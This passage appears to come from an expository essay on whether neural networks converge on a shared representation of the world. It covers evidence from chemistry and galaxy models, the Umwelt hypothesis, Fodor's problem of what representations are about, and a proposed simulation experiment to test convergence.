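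The researchers then separated unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, which were materials from OMat24, a dataset many of the models had trained on. On the familiar inputs, models with the same training data were more alike than models with the same architecture but different data. Poor models also differed from one another, which fits Huh and colleagues' remark, adapted from Tolstoy, that strong models are all alike and each weak model is weak in its own way.

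The unfamiliar inputs were large molecules. Almost every model performed badly on them, yet the models' representations contained almost the same information and had missed the same things. The models grouped by architecture instead of training data. This is the opposite of what Tolstoy's line would suggest, and a counterexample to inferring truth from agreement. Where the training data provide little information about an input, a network's inductive bias determines how it represents that input, so networks with similar biases will make similar mistakes.

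In one case, disagreement was a warning sign. The model MACE-OFF predicted the energies of the small molecules well but was unlike the other good models. On a broader range of chemistry, it did much worse than the model that the others resembled. A realist would expect this, since a model that succeeds in a different way from the others may have learned something that works only for cases like those it was trained on.

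Scientific data also reflect human choices, however. The models' training energies came from simulations using density functional theory, an approximate way of calculating how electrons behave, and different datasets used different versions of it. Networks trained on the same version may converge on its errors as well as on how matter behaves. Edamadaka and colleagues compared the other models with the most accurate materials model, which had also been trained on OMat24, so part of the convergence towards it may come from shared data.

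Astronomers have proposed galaxies as a better test. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) argues that different instruments' observations of the same galaxies fit into a single physical account, which researchers can use as an external reference to test whether networks are converging on the physics as well as on each other. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026) tracks these two kinds of convergence separately through the layers of 36 networks, using four datasets that match different observations of the same objects. The reference is limited, because the physical properties attached to each object are not direct measurements of it either.

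If networks had fully converged, combining them would gain nothing. Smith and Sourav (2026), in *Gestalt*, gave galaxy images to 22 existing networks from eight families, joined the lists of numbers they produced, and reduced the result to 1,024 numbers without further training. The combination was better than every one of the 22 networks on 19 of 21 measures of how well it predicted the galaxies' shapes and physical properties. It improved as they added networks and as the architectures became more varied.

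A simple model shows why variety could help. If each network's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two networks have correlation r, the average of n networks has error variance

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

With 22 networks and independent errors (r = 0), only 4.5% of the original variance remains, compared with 81% when r = 0.8. The benefit of mixing architectures suggests that networks with different designs make less similar errors, which would also make their agreement better evidence. But the same benefit would appear if each network recorded something the others left out, and then the networks would be complementary rather than converging on a single picture of the galaxy.

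### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) explains convergence without supposing that there is a best representation for networks to converge on. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used "Umwelt" to mean the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. A bee sees ultraviolet light but not red, so it can see markings on flowers that are invisible to people. On this hypothesis, what a system represents depends on its senses, body, goals, energy supply and surroundings, and two systems have similar representations to the extent that these constraints overlap. A neural network's constraints include its architecture, training data and objective.

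Bosch and colleagues think this explains why so many networks resemble each other and the human brain. Vision networks learn from photographs that people took of human surroundings, and often from categories that people named. Many of their designs borrow ideas about human vision, such as processing an image in stages. Researchers have mostly studied a narrow range of the possible constraints, so they can't tell whether they have found a universal representation or just the one that suits a human Umwelt. Huh and colleagues similarly concede that researchers often aim to imitate human abilities, and that available computer hardware favours some designs over others.

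If there is one best representation, a network that differs from it has learned badly or not enough. Bosch and colleagues reply that differences can be useful. Sharp vision, for example, takes a lot of resources and may be too slow for an animal that has to react to a predator-shaped blur. A network that detects tumours uses different features from one that recognises breeds of dog, and neither is a better model of the world. Bosch and colleagues also point out that the differences between species, between people, and between people and networks are systematic, which we wouldn't expect if they were only noise.

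This is a good argument against treating every difference as an error. It is weaker against Huh and colleagues, who already accept that narrow systems may find their own shortcuts, and that systems with different information can't converge completely. The bee example is also compatible with realism about patterns, because the ultraviolet markings are on the flower whether or not people can see them.

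A realist can also ask why constraints overlap. Bosch and colleagues accept that echolocation, sight, touch and whiskers can all reveal solid obstacles, and that the light receptors in eyes evolved several times independently. They see these as cases where particular Umwelten overlap. But a bat and a rat both represent walls because there are walls, so in this case the overlap has a cause in the world.

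Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, give the realist some experimental support. They broke down the representations of many vision networks into hundreds of thousands of dimensions and measured how widely each one was shared across networks. Networks with different architectures, tasks and training data shared a set of dimensions, and these were the ones that best matched activity in the human brain. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions made little difference to its similarity to the brain.

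A brain provides more independent evidence than another network does, because it has a different architecture and learns differently. But it learned from the same human surroundings that the photographs show. And if fewer than ten dimensions are enough, the shared part may be quite coarse, which would fit the earlier finding that vision and language networks agree much more about broad categories than about individual items.

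Researchers still disagree about what would happen with much more data and capacity. Huh and colleagues expect general-purpose systems to keep converging. Bosch and colleagues lean towards thinking that systematic differences would remain, since a bee with a larger brain and more experience still wouldn't have human representations. They don't claim to have settled the philosophical debate about realism, but argue for judging representations by usefulness because this is closer to how cognitive scientists already work.

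### What is a shared representation about?

Even if independent networks did converge, their agreement would not settle what their representations were about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make this point with a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about the mind. Suppose a certain brain state usually occurs when you see a dog, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. We want to say that the state represents dogs and that you misperceived the horse. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and you made no mistake. The light reflected by the dog and the image on your retina also cause the state, so we need a reason to say that it is about the dog and not about them.

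Similarity scores can't provide this reason, because they compare how two networks' internal numbers vary over the same inputs. If both networks have a state that responds to dogs and to some horses in poor light, they will get a high score, whichever description of the state is right.

One well-known solution is to look at what a state is for. On this view, a state represents dogs if it developed because it helped the animal deal with dogs. The philosopher Donald Davidson's Swampman is a test case for this idea. It is an exact copy of a person, created when lightning strikes a swamp. The copy has no history, so by this account its states represent nothing, although it behaves just like the original. Nicholas Shea accepts that this is true at first, but argues that the copy's states come to represent things as it interacts with its surroundings and learns from success and failure. Networks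 get this kind of history from training. Landau and Keren therefore don't deny that networks can represent the world, but they ask researchers to show which internal states do so, what the rest of the network uses them for, and how they contribute to its successes and failures.

The experiment that inserted one language model's representations into another shows why similarity is not enough. In one successful trial, the inserted representation came from the question "What is the square of 9?", and the receiving model wrote about the area of a triangle. In another, a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle led to text about how many legs animals have. The representations affected the output, but not as they would have in the original model. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the experiment transferred the carrier of a representation but not its meaning.

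Landau and Keren argue against a strong reading of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, on which convergence shows that networks are recovering the structure of reality. They allow a weaker reading, on which networks arrive at a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. Their argument is compatible with networks sharing real patterns, because a pattern only has to shorten descriptions and support predictions. But if the argument is right, we can't infer that networks agree about dogs just because they agree with each other. Similarly, the faint image features were patterns in photographs but not necessarily in cats.

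They also cite Gröger and colleagues' finding that larger networks can score higher by chance. But that finding is about whether networks agree at all, and Fodor's problem would remain even if every score were reliable.

### An experiment that could decide

To separate the world's influence from the other causes, researchers would need networks that have as little as possible in common except the world, and they would need to know what that world contains. They could simulate a town where some cameras follow whatever interests the simulated residents, others point in random directions, and microphones pick up echoes. Separate networks would learn from each kind of recording, without sharing any examples. Within each group, the researchers would vary the objective, architecture and network size independently, and give the largest networks many tasks.

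They would then make every kind of recording of new scenes, give each network its own kind, and compare the representations. The comparison should cover only what all the recordings reveal, such as the position and shape of solid objects, because both sides already accept that an echo can't convey colour. Comparing untrained networks would show how much similarity comes from the architecture and the scenes alone. The table gives invented figures for the overlap between two networks' nearest neighbours, to show what each side should expect.

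| Pairs of networks | Small networks | Large networks, if there is one best representation | Large networks, if constraints decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of training | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Different kinds of training | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

If Huh and colleagues are right, the gap between the rows should close as the networks grow. If Bosch and colleagues are right, it should remain, and each group should keep an advantage on the kind of task it was trained for. The result might also differ by property. For example, all the networks might come to agree about where the walls are but still group objects differently.

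The simulation would also help with Landau and Keren's question. The researchers could move one cat and nothing else in the town, and see which part of each network's representation changed. They could then alter that part directly and check whether the network's predictions about the cat changed to match. If both tests succeeded in networks from every group, that would be good reason to say that the networks agreed about the cat, and not just about their recordings.

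But people would have to write the simulation, and they would probably fill it with the kinds of object they already recognise. Bosch and colleagues therefore recommend a wider range of real conditions, including senses such as smell and echolocation, networks with bodies, and networks with brain-like limits on energy or wiring. An easier start would be to compare Raugel and colleagues' three networks, which differ only in the images they learned from, with one another on a fourth kind of image that none of them was trained on.
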